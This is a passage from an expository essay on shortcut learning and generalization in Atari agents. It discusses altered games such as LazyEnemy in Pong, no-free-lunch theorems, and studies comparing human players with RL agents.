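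This reasoning resembles a common assumption in research on cause and effect. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) favors features with a causal link to the outcome because they tend to stay stable when the setting changes. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) describes changes of setting as "sparse", meaning that only a few causal mechanisms change at a time. LazyEnemy fits this description because it changes how the opponent moves but not the ball. But these are assumptions about which kinds of change are likely, and data from one unchanging game cannot confirm them.

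The argument can also apply to Boxing, where agents failed when their own boxer changed colour. In training, colour always identified the right boxer, but so did the joystick, which moved only that boxer, whatever its colour. An agent could find its boxer in any colour by pressing a direction and watching which figure moved. This would take a moment at the start of the game and bring no extra reward in training, where colour was already enough to identify the boxer.

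### Where the causal argument stops

The argument works for changes to the rules, but not for changes to the picture. If the ball became invisible while the opponent kept following it, copying the opponent would be the safer policy. The ball already flickers on the Atari screen, so a policy that doesn't depend on seeing it might be reasonable. A prior that made such changes more likely than changes to the opponent's behaviour would favour the shortcut.

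The opponent's position doesn't affect whether the agent returns the ball, but its movements help determine whether the agent wins the point. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that a deep Q-network learned an unreturnable "kill shot" aimed at the upper or lower part of the board. *Memento 3* (2026) presents a system that learns an executable model of Pong and uses it to choose moves, and likewise treats the opponent's behaviour as something the agent has to model alongside the movement of the ball. A cue can therefore be causal and still be unreliable on altered versions. The opponent's weakness helps cause the agent's points, but it may disappear in a version with a better opponent.

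Some of Pong's mechanics are also difficult to learn from the screen. Bellemare and colleagues found that predicting the exact movement of the player's paddle requires knowing the last 18 actions, and that the paddle moves only every other frame. An agent that sees just the last few screens lacks part of this information.

An agent can earn a high return without using the information in the game's transitions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs close to optimally under a large set of changes to that environment. A high score in one fixed game falls far short of that condition.

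### Agents that learn to predict Pong

Some agents learn directly from transitions. They train a world model, which predicts the next observation from past observations and actions, and improve their policy by practising inside it. If causal information were easy to extract from the data, these agents should model the ball well.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested this with five such agents. After training each agent, they froze its world model and trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it. Each new policy then played 20 episodes of real Pong.

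| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the original agents played Pong well, but their models were poor substitutes for the game. In some predicted sequences, the ball disappeared or reversed direction for no reason. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model used during training needs to be accurate only near the situations the current policy reaches, because new experience keeps correcting it. When they froze models partway through training, the results only partly supported this explanation. The comparison used one training run per agent. STORM's main problem was that its model responded poorly to the player's actions, not that it failed to predict the ball.

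The researchers then trained world models on a fixed recording of 100,000 steps, with and without an extra penalty for errors in the part of the picture containing the ball. For four of the five designs, policies trained in the models with the penalty scored 5.8 to 12 points higher. The fifth, STORM, stayed at −21. Both sets of models used the same recording, so it contained information about the ball that ordinary training had not used. But the researchers had to specify that the ball was important. The result supports both the claim that the data contain the causal information and the defenders' point that a learner needs guidance to pick it out.

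A learner with other built-in assumptions can get a usable model from very little play. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write many small programs, each describing one regularity, such as how an object moves after a collision. A statistical procedure weighted the programs by how well they predicted a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames. The agent then used the combined model to plan its moves. It scored −12.33 on ordinary Pong and −13.67 on a version with three balls and three opponents, for which it had no demonstration. Random play scored −20.67 and −20.00, respectively.

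The small drop is limited evidence that knowledge of how a ball and a paddle behave can carry over to an altered game. The system received a list of objects instead of the screen, and its language model had prior knowledge from its own training. The system could also take up to 3,000 further steps before the evaluation, so this was not a strict zero-shot test. It still lost both games heavily.

### What it costs to hedge

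Preparing for altered versions can lower the return in the original game, and then the shortcut may be rational even across possible games. Suppose that the robot zookeeper spends a fraction w of its time in new zoos and reads a fraction m of their maps correctly. It reads every familiar map without error, so peeking is better only if

w(1 − m) > 0.05

If the robot reads 80% of new maps correctly, it should peek only if more than a quarter of its visits are to new zoos. An agent that will almost always play the training game can reasonably accept failure elsewhere in exchange for a higher score in that game.

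Hedging can also make learning harder. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) studies how much interaction an agent needs to learn to act well in several environments. It defines a condition under which the environments have very similar rules and rewards and share an optimal policy. *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues) cites theoretical work suggesting that, in the worst case, efficient generalisation is impossible unless the environments share an optimal policy. Ordinary Pong and LazyEnemy nearly meet this requirement, since following the ball works in both.

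Investigating during the test also has drawbacks. Zisselman and colleagues developed a method called ExpGen, which trains ten networks to earn reward and another to explore as widely as possible. When too few of the ten agree on an action, the exploring network takes over for a while. On new levels, ExpGen scored 8.3 in Maze and 7.4 in Heist, well above LEEP, but it needs eleven networks. The researchers also warn that in some settings one wrong exploratory action could be disastrous. A wrong turn in a maze usually only wastes time, but exploring in Pong while the ball approaches can lose the agent a point.

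The Pong agents' scores give little support to the argument that relying on the shortcut is rational. The readable agent that could not see the opponent did as well on ordinary Pong as the one that could, so ignoring the shortcut did not measurably lower the score. Any disadvantage lay in having to learn to follow a small, flickering ball instead of a larger, steadier cue.

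## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove about altered games

Following the ball seemed the safer policy in Pong because it relies on fewer regularities than copying the opponent. That comparison depends on an assumption about which regularities are likely to break. Defenders can object that a learner has no basis for such an assumption about games it has never seen, citing the no-free-lunch theorems. These results from the 1990s imply that all learners do equally well on average over all possible problems.

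### Two theorems and their conditions

The theorem closest to this dispute is about supervised learning, in which an algorithm sees examples of inputs with their correct outputs and then predicts the outputs for other inputs. David Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared algorithms by their errors on inputs outside the training set. In its simplest form, the theorem has these conditions:

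- The possible inputs and outputs are finite in number, and a target f assigns the correct output to every input.
- The algorithm receives a training set d and produces a guess at f.
- Only inputs outside d count towards the error C, and how often each of them comes up does not depend on f.
- All wrong outputs cost the same.
- All targets are equally likely.

Any two algorithms A and B then have the same expected error:

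E(C | d, A) = E(C | d, B)

With k possible outputs, this error is 1 − 1/k, the same as for random guessing. The size of the training set makes no difference, as long as some inputs remain outside it. The result also covers cross-validation, the standard practice of trying several algorithms on held-back data and keeping the best, which on average does no better than keeping the worst.

The other theorem is about optimisation, the search for the best of many options. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, assume a finite set of points and a finite set of values. A problem f gives each point a value. A search algorithm evaluates one point at a time, chooses the next in light of what it has found, and never returns to an old point. Let v be the sequence of values it has found after m evaluations. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, the sum over all possible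 problems is the same:

Σ_f P(v | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(v | f, m, a₂)

Any measure of success that depends only on v therefore has the same average for both algorithms. On average, an algorithm that always moves towards higher values finds the maximum no sooner than one that always moves towards lower values.

Training an agent resembles such a search, with policies as the points and returns as the values. A zero-shot test allows no further search, so the supervised theorem is closer to the defenders' case. It still does not fit a game exactly, because an agent's actions affect which screens come next. Kirk and colleagues think "some analogy" of the optimisation theorem probably applies to zero-shot generalisation, so that improving generalisation in some settings could harm it in others, but they do not prove this.

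### A proof for the toy game

We can prove the idea by counting cases in the toy version of Pong, where the ball and the opponent are always on the same side of the agent's paddle during training. The agent therefore never sees two combinations of cues during training, the ball above with the opponent below or the reverse. Suppose an altered version makes one of the three actions correct for each of these combinations. There are 3² = 9 such versions, and suppose they are all equally likely.

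Take any deterministic policy. It has one action for each unseen combination, and its results over the nine versions are always these:

| Unseen combinations where the policy is right | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Exactly one | 4 |
| Neither | 4 |

The policy averages (1 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 4 × 0) / 9 = 2/3 correct actions out of two, so it is right one time in three. The calculation doesn't depend on which actions the policy chooses, so the result is the same for following the ball, copying the opponent and waiting. A policy that chooses at random also scores one in three, since any action it picks has a one-in-three chance of being correct.

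Learning during the test would not help either. Suppose the agent learns that "up" is correct when the ball is above and the opponent below. Three of the nine versions remain, one for each possible correct action in the other combination, so the agent's chance of choosing correctly in that combination is still one in three. With A actions and any number of unseen observations, the average chance of choosing correctly on each is 1/A, or one in 18 for the full set of Atari actions.

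### From equal averages to an unfair test

Defenders can build the following argument on this result:

1. The training game leaves open which action is correct on observations that never occur in it.
2. Averaged over all the ways of settling this, every policy does equally well.
3. So no policy that masters the training game is better prepared for altered versions than any other.
4. A tester who gives higher marks to agents that follow the ball is therefore rewarding a lucky guess.
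5. Such a test is unfair.

The weak step is from 2 to 3. Equal averages over all possible versions imply equal preparation for the test only if the test versions are a uniform sample of all possible versions. If some versions are ruled out, the averages can differ. In the toy game, suppose the agent knows only that waiting never returns a ball that is above or below the paddle. Four versions remain, and across them following the ball and copying the opponent are each right half the time, while waiting is never right.

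The tie also depends on every mistake losing the same number of points, which is rarely true in a game. Suppose a wrong move loses a full point and a wrong wait loses half a point. Over all nine versions, always moving loses an average of 2/3 of a point per unseen combination and always waiting loses 1/3, so always waiting is the better policy even under the uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, likewise note that the theorems can fail for other measures of error.

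### What a uniform draw of altered games would look like

In a uniform draw, the correct action on each unseen screen is independent of the correct action on every other, so two screens that differ by one pixel are no more likely to share a correct action than two screens with nothing in common. With 18 equally likely actions, the chance that ten nearly identical screens all share the same correct action is 1 in 18⁹, or about 1 in 200 billion. A player could learn such a game only by memorising the correct action for each screen.

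Testers do not produce games like this. LazyEnemy changes only how the opponent moves, and agents trained directly on it play it well. Testers' collections also do not satisfy the conditions of the optimisation theorem. For a limited set of equally likely problems, that theorem holds exactly when the set is closed under permutation, according to a summary by Igel and Toussaint (2003) reproduced on Martin Sewell's website *No Free Lunch Theorems*. This means that shuffling any problem's values among the points must produce a problem that is also in the set.

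In the toy game, nine of the 81 deterministic policies earn the top return. A collection closed under permutation would need a separate version for each possible set of nine top policies, or about 260 billion versions. By comparison, HackAtari has just over 220 variations across all its games.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, make the objection general. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a piece of data x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Data with a pattern have short programs, but there are too few short programs to cover more than a tiny fraction of all possible data. For a random string of n bits,

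P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1 − k)

so at most one string in about 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. A uniform average is therefore almost entirely an average over data without any pattern to learn. Goldblum and colleagues prove that if the correct labels in a dataset are random, no model of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing, even on its own training data, once the dataset is large enough.

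The same counting applies to altered games. Suppose a tester's change takes 1,000 characters of code, or 8,000 bits, and determines the correct action on 10,000 new screens. There are 18^10,000 possible tables of correct actions, or about 2^41,700. Programs no longer than the tester's can produce fewer than 2^8,001 of these tables, even with the original game as input. The chance that a uniform draw from all the tables would produce one of them is below one in 2^33,000.

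Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns even on data from outside the field they were designed for. They turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, and a network built for vision still learned to classify them well. Untrained language models with random starting values produced simple repeating sequences far more often than complex ones. The researchers call the theorems' assumptions "completely misaligned with the real world".

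This answers the appeal to a uniform average but does not help the critics much with Pong. "Move towards the ball" and "move towards the opponent's height" are about equally simple rules, so a preference for simplicity hardly favours either one. Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish between a problem that a learner cannot solve and a test case unlike anything in its training, and their results are about the first.

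### Wolpert's replies

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) uses a uniform distribution over problems as a tool for proving other results, not as a claim about real problems. One of these results is that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches P(f), the probabilities of the problems it will actually face. Showing that P(f) is not uniform does not identify which algorithm matches it. A preference for short programs is another assumption about P(f), so results that rely on it are consistent with the theorems.

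Wolpert also shows that the algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible distributions of problems, P(f), instead of over all problems. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) repeats that, loosely speaking, "as many priors" favour one algorithm as favour its rival, but adds that there are also many "free lunch" theorems.

The toy game supports part of this reply. Suppose the agent knows that the altered version has a simple structure, in which either the ball or the opponent gives the right action in both unseen combinations. Only two versions remain. Following the ball is perfect in one and always wrong in the other, and copying the opponent does the reverse. The two policies are still tied, so knowing that there is some structure gives no reason to prefer either.

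But the structure lets the agent learn from a single disagreement between the cues. It could then work out the correct action in the other combination, which it could not do under the uniform assumption. If p is the probability that the ball is the reliable cue, following the ball is right with probability p and copying the opponent is right with probability 1 − p. Any reason to put p above one half breaks the tie in favour of the ball, and the causal argument about Pong is such a reason.

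Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject treating all distributions over problems as equal, because this is another uniform assumption and needs as much justification as the original one. They argue that critics were wrong to accept the burden of proof, since it was up to Wolpert to justify the uniform distribution. They also doubt that assigning objective probabilities to all possible learning problems is meaningful.

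That doubt matters less for altered games, because testers publish lists of their alterations, so P(f) is largely a human choice that anyone can inspect. The defenders can still complain that nobody gave the agent this information. Soemers and colleagues observe that agents usually can't adapt to a new problem immediately because they receive no description of it, and propose writing descriptions that agents can use. The complaint about missing information may be justified, but it doesn't depend on the no-free-lunch theorems.

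### What remains without the uniform assumption

Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept a weaker result that does not require assigning probabilities to problems. For every algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. Each of these algorithms must therefore have an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

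It does not follow that all algorithms are equally justified. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules chosen by the user. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that we should judge such a method by how well it does with the model it has been given. One method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training examples. With F candidates and n independent examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

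√(ln F / 2n)

With the toy game's 81 deterministic policies and 1,000 independent examples, the limit is about 4.7 percentage points. A method that picked the candidate with the most errors would choose one close to the worst. This is a good reason to prefer one method to the other when both choose from the same candidates.

The guarantee assumes that test cases come from the same source as the training examples, so it does not cover altered versions of the game. Nine of the 81 policies make no errors in training, and the method may return any of them. The training data cannot narrow these down further, so the choice among them has to come from the model. If a designer removes the opponent from the agent's input, only nine of the 81 policies remain possible, and only one of those, moving towards the ball, fits the training data.

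In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this difficulty with the word "grue", which he invented for anything that is green if people first examine it before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two statements predict different colours for emeralds first examined later. Similarly, a rule that follows the ball in ordinary Pong and the opponent in every other version fits the training data perfectly. Goodman tried to explain why some descriptions are suitable for predicting new cases and others are not, and he called this suitability projectability.

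### When similar environments are still hard to learn

Reinforcement learning has its own results about similar environments. Malik and colleagues consider environments with the same states and actions, episodes of H steps and total rewards between 0 and 1. Let ξ_R be the largest difference between two environments M₁ and M₂ in the reward for any state and action. Let ξ_T be the largest difference in the probability of any outcome of an action. Then for every policy π,

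|J(π, M₁) − J(π, M₂)| ≤ H(ξ_R + ξ_T)

If episodes last 1,000 steps, rewards stay the same and no probability changes by more than 0.00001, a policy's expected return changes by at most 0.01, so alterations this small are harmless for any agent.

Once the differences reach the order of 1/H, the guarantee is lost. Malik and colleagues construct a family of environments with identical, deterministic transitions and only slightly different rewards. Each is easy to solve alone, and a single policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them. The learner may even try any action in any state without having to play its way there. Yet to have an even chance of finding a policy whose average return is within 0.25 of the best linear policy's, it needs a number of trials on the order of

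min(A^H, 2^d)

where A is the number of actions and d the number of features that describe a state and action. With three actions and 20 steps, A^H is already about 3.5 billion. A similar result holds if the rewards are identical and the transitions differ slightly.

A learner that solves each environment separately can miss a policy that solves them all. In a small example with two environments, the agent first goes left or right and then chooses up or down. After going left, "up" earns the full reward in both environments. After going right, "up" earns it in one environment and "down" in the other. If the learner solves each environment separately, left and right look equally good because each can lead to the full reward, but a single policy that goes right can succeed in only one of the two.

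Malik and colleagues show that a stronger condition removes this problem when the environments share deterministic transitions. The condition is that one policy must be close to optimal from every state in every environment, including states it would never reach itself. Their algorithm works forward one step at a time. It tries each action in a sample of environments, estimates the best return still available afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average estimate. Because the same policy is near-optimal everywhere, these averages describe returns that a single policy can earn. The number of trials then grows only polynomially with episode length and the number of actions.

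These results imply that a change like LazyEnemy can look slight to a person and still be large mathematically. While the ball approaches the agent, the opponent's next position is often certain to differ from its position in ordinary Pong. That makes ξ_T equal to 1, its maximum, so the limit on the change in return is at least H, which excludes no possible change. Critics therefore can't infer that an agent should cope with an alteration merely because it is small.

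Following the ball is close to the shared policy that the stronger condition requires, but the positive theorem does not cover LazyEnemy because the transitions differ. Malik and colleagues call their setting a toy one. The lower bound does not help defenders much either. It applies to the hardest cases the researchers could construct, which Pong may not resemble at all. It also applies to learners that can practise in many environments, whereas an agent trained on one fixed game has only one.

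### Testing an assumption together with the data

Training data alone never determine how a policy behaves on new observations, so an altered game always tests the data and the learner's assumptions together. For example, the two PPO agents that ended up 27 points apart on LazyEnemy trained on the same game, one with the whole screen and the other with the background masked out. The game offered both the same information, so apart from chance variation between training runs, the difference must come mainly from how the designers set up the agents' input.

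Some assumptions are much more reasonable than others. Suppose a learner initially sees a one-in-a-million chance that nearly identical screens call for the same action, and otherwise expects the uniform assumption to hold. It then finds that one action is right on ten nearly identical screens. Under the uniform assumption, this would be a one-in-200-billion coincidence, so the odds are now about 200,000 to 1 that nearly identical screens call for the same action. Choosing between the ball and the opponent is harder because ordinary Pong offers much less evidence, but a learner can still have better reasons for one choice than for the other.

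## Whether human players are a fair standard of comparison

People seem to choose their moves for reasons that still apply when a game is altered. Someone who has practised Freeway with moving traffic can also cross the road when every car is stopped, although this never happens in the original game. Critics conclude that a gap in the training data is a poor excuse for an agent's failure, since people cope with the same gap. This assumes that people and agents start from similar positions.

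### The 2025 experiment

The LazyEnemy scores of the six kinds of agent come from a larger experiment by Delfosse and colleagues. M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 are later variants of the deep Q-network, and IMPALA is a method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. Each agent had trained for 200 million frames on a single original game. The researchers trained the PPO agents themselves and downloaded the others. They used 17 games and about 30 alterations, with one to four alterations per game. Every agent played 30 episodes of each version with no further training.

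Most of the alterations were meant to simplify the games, so that human players would score at least as well as before. Earlier tests had often made games harder, which makes an agent's lower score ambiguous because people's scores may fall too. Delfosse and colleagues argue that if people find the altered version no harder, an agent's drop in score must come from what it learned in training.

To check this, the researchers recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The study covered 15 games with one alteration each, and each participant played only one game. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, spent another 15 playing it for a score, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. They received £7 and a bonus of up to £3 for high scores. The researchers avoided professional gamers, who might do well on any game.

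The paper gives different numbers of participants. It reports that 160 people completed the study, and its main text mentions both 134 and 128. The appendix gives 128 as the final number, after the researchers excluded people who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. That is between eight and nine people per game.

These are some of the average scores, with the original game first and the altered version second:

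| Game | Alteration | People | Deep Q-network | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | Ice blocks aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
| River Raid | Player can shoot only at unavoidable obstacles | 2,407 → 13,223 | 14,030 → 757 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest | Enemies disabled | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 |
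| Breakout | Paddle and ball coloured red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Pong | LazyEnemy | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Bank Heist | Two banks replaced by police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,064 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |

To compare games with different scoring, Delfosse and colleagues subtracted the score of random play from each result and calculated the relative change:

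Change = [(altered − random on altered) − (original − random on original)] / |original − random on original|

A player who doubles their margin over random play has a change of +100%, and one who falls to the level of random play has a change of −100%.

Human scores rose sharply on 11 of the 15 games and more modestly on Breakout and Star Gunner. They slipped on Bank Heist and fell notably only on Ms. Pac-Man, by 37%. The agents available for Ms. Pac-Man lost between 67% and 98% there. IMPALA coped best of the six overall, but even IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. (Agents that received objects instead of raw pixels also lost heavily on most changes to the rules.)

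### How the choice of games and the scoring affect the result

For the 15 alterations, Delfosse and colleagues chose ones on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do as well or better. The comparison shows that such alterations exist, but it can't show how often people adapt better than agents, because the sample wasn't random.

The agents did well on some alterations that the human study left out. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving, the deep Q-network's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106. PPO scored slightly more in Breakout when all the bricks were red. In Freeway, several agents scored higher when the cars stopped at the edge of the road, including M-DQN, whose score rose from 34 to 40. M-DQN scored almost nothing in the version of Freeway that people played, where the cars also stood still.

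The percentages also don't show large differences in skill. In ordinary Pong, the participants averaged −15.2, not far above the −20.6 of random play. They gained three points on LazyEnemy, which counts as a change of +55%. The same gain would be only 8% for the deep Q-network, which averaged 19. The network's score could rise by at most two points and fall by 40, while the participants' score could rise by 36 and fall by less than six.

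In Boxing, participants did slightly worse than random play on both versions. Their average went from −2.8 to −0.9, which the formula turns into a gain of 53%. These scores hardly show that people had learned to box, let alone transferred the skill. Similarly, Bowling counts as one of IMPALA's ten large losses even though the agent's score rose from 45 to 62, because random play rose further, from 63 to 90.

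Even after their performance dropped, the agents often played better than the participants. On seven of the 15 altered games, at least one of the six agents had a higher average than the participants. In Space Invaders and Star Gunner, every agent tested did.

None of this explains the largest differences. In Frostbite, River Raid and Seaquest, people started well below the deep Q-network and finished far above it. A ceiling on the agents' scores can't explain why an agent fell from 14,030 points to 757 while beginners reached 13,223.

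### Practice and instructions

All participants played the altered version last, after 25 to 30 minutes on the original. Delfosse and colleagues describe no control group that spent the final 15 minutes on the original game, so nobody can separate the effect of the alteration from that of practice. Small gains, such as the rise from 8 to 10 in Breakout, could come from practice alone. The fivefold gain in River Raid after half an hour of play probably has another cause, such as an easier way to score.

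Fatigue may have had the opposite effect. Most Ms. Pac-Man players already did slightly worse in the first scored period than in practice, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest tiredness as a likely reason for the further drop on the new maze. They also suggest that players may have settled on a safe route that the new maze no longer allowed. If so, people had overfitted to the original game after only half an hour.

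People could also learn during the test. Their scores are based on all the episodes they played in 15 minutes, so a participant who was confused at first had time to recover, whereas the agents' networks were frozen, as a zero-shot test requires. People's scores in their first episode of the altered game would be a closer comparison. The researchers logged each full session, so their data should allow this.

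Letting the agents learn for 15 minutes would probably not have closed the gap, because 15 minutes at 60 frames per second is 54,000 frames, about 1/3,700 of their original training. But the finding would then partly be that people learn faster, which is a different criticism from saying that the agents originally learned the wrong thing.

The participants also had instructions. The paper reproduces a sample page that they saw before playing Freeway. It explains the goal, scoring and controls, and under "Modification Description" it states that all cars are stopped. It is unclear how many participants saw a description of the modification, since the consent form speaks of "unknown changes" and a later questionnaire asked people to identify the modification. Even a description of the original game is more than any agent received. In Kangaroo, a player who knows that the aim is to rescue the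 joey has a reason to climb, which an agent can discover only by reaching the top.

That knowledge affects what counts as a simplification. With the monkeys and coconuts removed, people's scores in Kangaroo rose from 460 to 2,431, but the PPO agents trained directly on this version never found the points at the top. The change made the game easier for people who knew where to go, but not for agents that had to learn this from the score.

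### Reaction times and expert scores

People and agents also differ in physical skill. The psychologist Christopher Madan argues in *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans* (2020) that fast reactions and precise timing give agents an advantage unrelated to strategy. DeepMind limited how much of the map AlphaStar, its agent for the war game StarCraft II, could see at once and how many actions it could take per minute. Madan doubts that these limits made the contest equal, because people waste many of their actions and AlphaStar does not.

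In Atari games, the agents' quick reactions mostly raise their scores on the original version. Many of the alterations in the human study remove the need for quick reactions by stopping the cars, fixing the ice in place or disabling the enemies. People gain a lot from this, whereas an agent that already reacted in time gains little. Part of the human improvement may therefore come from removing a handicap the agents never had, but that can't explain why the agents' scores fell.

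Madan proposes comparing agents with people who use tools to slow a game down and choose each button press frame by frame. Players already use such tools to record the fastest possible run through a game. On altered games, this method would compare how people and agents plan, and the results would depend less on how quickly they can press a button.

Expert scores are another weak point. Delfosse and colleagues report that IMPALA's average across the altered games was still above that of expert humans, whose scores they took from an earlier study. The expert score for Kangaroo is 3,035, the same figure Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. Madan notes that it appears to come from a single professional tester who was probably not an expert in any of the games, and that the record for Kangaroo is 47,800. "Superhuman" in this literature often means better than a capable tester with limited practice.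 The measure of change avoids this problem because it doesn't use expert scores.

### A test on which people did worse

One small experiment reversed the usual result by using an alteration that does not suit people. *On Structured Domain Generation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bono, 2022), a master's thesis from Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory, added random noise to the rules of a simplified Pac-Man. Moving right, which ordinarily takes Pac-Man one square to the right, now had some chance of leading to any other position of Pac-Man and the ghosts.

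Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, give a formula for such noise in a later paper. If p_ij is the original probability that an action leads from state i to state j, and |S| is the number of states, the new probability is

(|S| p_ij + δ_ij) / (|S| + Σ_j δ_ij)

where each δ_ij is a random number. Multiplying by |S| keeps the intended move likely even in a game with many states. For example, if every δ were 0.1, about one move in eleven would end in an arbitrary state. The size of the noise also gives researchers a measure of how far an altered game is from the original, which changes such as new colours or a new maze lack.

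Bono tested people and agents at 20 noise levels on two small mazes. The agents, which trained without noise, were a deep Q-network and a simpler learner that stores a separate value for every action in every state. Bono averaged the results of 200 agents at each level. The human players first had to reach a qualifying score on the ordinary game, then played noisy versions for 30 to 40 minutes, long enough for each person to play about half the levels. The human averages come from 20 people.

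People did worse than the agents on both mazes, and the gap was wider on the smaller one. Bono suspects that slow reactions explain this. When Pac-Man jumps to a new square, a person needs a moment to find him, and a ghost is more likely to be next to him in a small maze. The agents did not have this delay, because the program had them choose an action at each step.

Bono concludes that the alterations researchers usually choose may be "unfavorable for the agent and more natural for humans", which would make the standard test "an unfair comparison". Bono calls the thesis a pilot study and its results preliminary. The later paper has no human participants, so the finding about people rests on those 20 players. If reaction time explains that finding, the experiment is weak evidence about understanding. Random jumps also give players nothing to work out, so they test whether a player can recover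 from accidents more than whether the player can recognise a changed rule.

Even so, the experiment supports the narrower claim that whether people or agents do better depends on the alteration. A tester who picks only changes that make sense to people has therefore partly decided the result in advance.

The later paper is more useful for understanding the agents. Bono and colleagues built 60 versions of small Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout games, using noise and changes such as teleporting ghosts. On each altered version, they compared agents trained on the original game with agents trained directly on that version. In several cases, the agents trained on the original game scored higher. This tended to happen when both groups had explored much the same combinations of states and actions. When their exploration differed greatly, the agents trained on the altered version usually did better.

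So an agent trained on one version does not necessarily fail on another. But this result is only a limited reply to the defenders, because the main experiments used simple learners that received the positions of everything in a small grid, and each trained for only 1,000 episodes. Noise makes the consequences of an action harder to learn, so some reference agents may have scored far below the best possible.

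### What people already know

People playing Freeway for the first time have already crossed real roads. They know that cars can stop, that a stationary car is less dangerous than a moving one, and that a change of colour seldom changes what a car does. When they cope with an altered version, they are using evidence from outside the game that the agent never had.

Dubey and colleagues, whose 2018 study found that an agent could learn a static game faster without a picture, also measured how much this kind of knowledge helps players. They made a simple platform game and asked people to play versions that each removed something familiar. One version replaced the recognisable pictures with plain coloured blocks, so that nobody could identify a ladder or a hazard by its appearance. Another made objects hard to tell from the background, and a third made things of the same kind look different from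 one another. The researchers also changed the physics, for instance by altering the direction of gravity.

People finished the original game in about two minutes. On a version that made several kinds of prior knowledge useless at once, they needed more than 20. A reinforcement learning agent took about as long on most of the altered versions as on the original. It struggled mainly when things of the same kind no longer looked alike, which makes sense because its network was built to treat similar patches of the picture similarly.

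This experiment measured how quickly players learned an unfamiliar game, so it isn't a direct test of transfer. But it shows that much of people's advantage depends on games looking and behaving like the world they know. The alterations in the 2025 human study mostly preserve that resemblance, since players can still recognise a red paddle as a paddle and a sea without enemies as a sea. Scrambling the pictures while keeping the rules could make people look inflexible, yet an agent trained on the scrambled game might do about as well as one trained on the original.

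The human results therefore don't refute the defenders' third premise, that nothing in the agent's observations or rewards indicated which features would matter, because people succeeded with information from elsewhere. Their success does show that many of the altered games can be played with ordinary knowledge. A critic can reasonably say that a useful agent ought to have such knowledge, but it is harder to argue that the agent should have obtained it from 200 million frames of Freeway.

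### Whether the knowledge has to be built in

In 2017, researchers debated how an agent might get this knowledge. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued that people learn quickly because they build models of what causes what, and because they have an early grasp of physical objects and other people's goals, which the paper called "start-up software". They also thought that people reuse parts of what they know in new combinations, and get better at learning as they learn more.

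One of Lake and colleagues' main examples was Frostbite. A person who has learned the game can immediately try to finish with the lowest possible score, or to touch each block of ice exactly once. The deep Q-network can't switch like this, because it stores how much of the usual reward each action is likely to bring. Lake and colleagues took this flexibility as a sign that people learn a model of the game that they can use for many purposes, whereas the agent learns a policy for one.

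The journal published their article with replies from other researchers. In *Building on Prior Knowledge without Building It in*, Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues agreed that people rely heavily on earlier knowledge but objected to giving machines ready-made representations of it. They thought a neural network could learn this knowledge and then use it to learn new tasks faster. Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind accepted most of the list of ingredients but wanted agents to develop their own models with as little hand-engineering as possible.

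The disagreement was narrower than it may appear. Lake and colleagues argued that people have the start-up software by the time they learn a game like Frostbite, but did not insist that it is innate. Both sides could therefore agree that an untrained network facing its first game lacks something an adult has.

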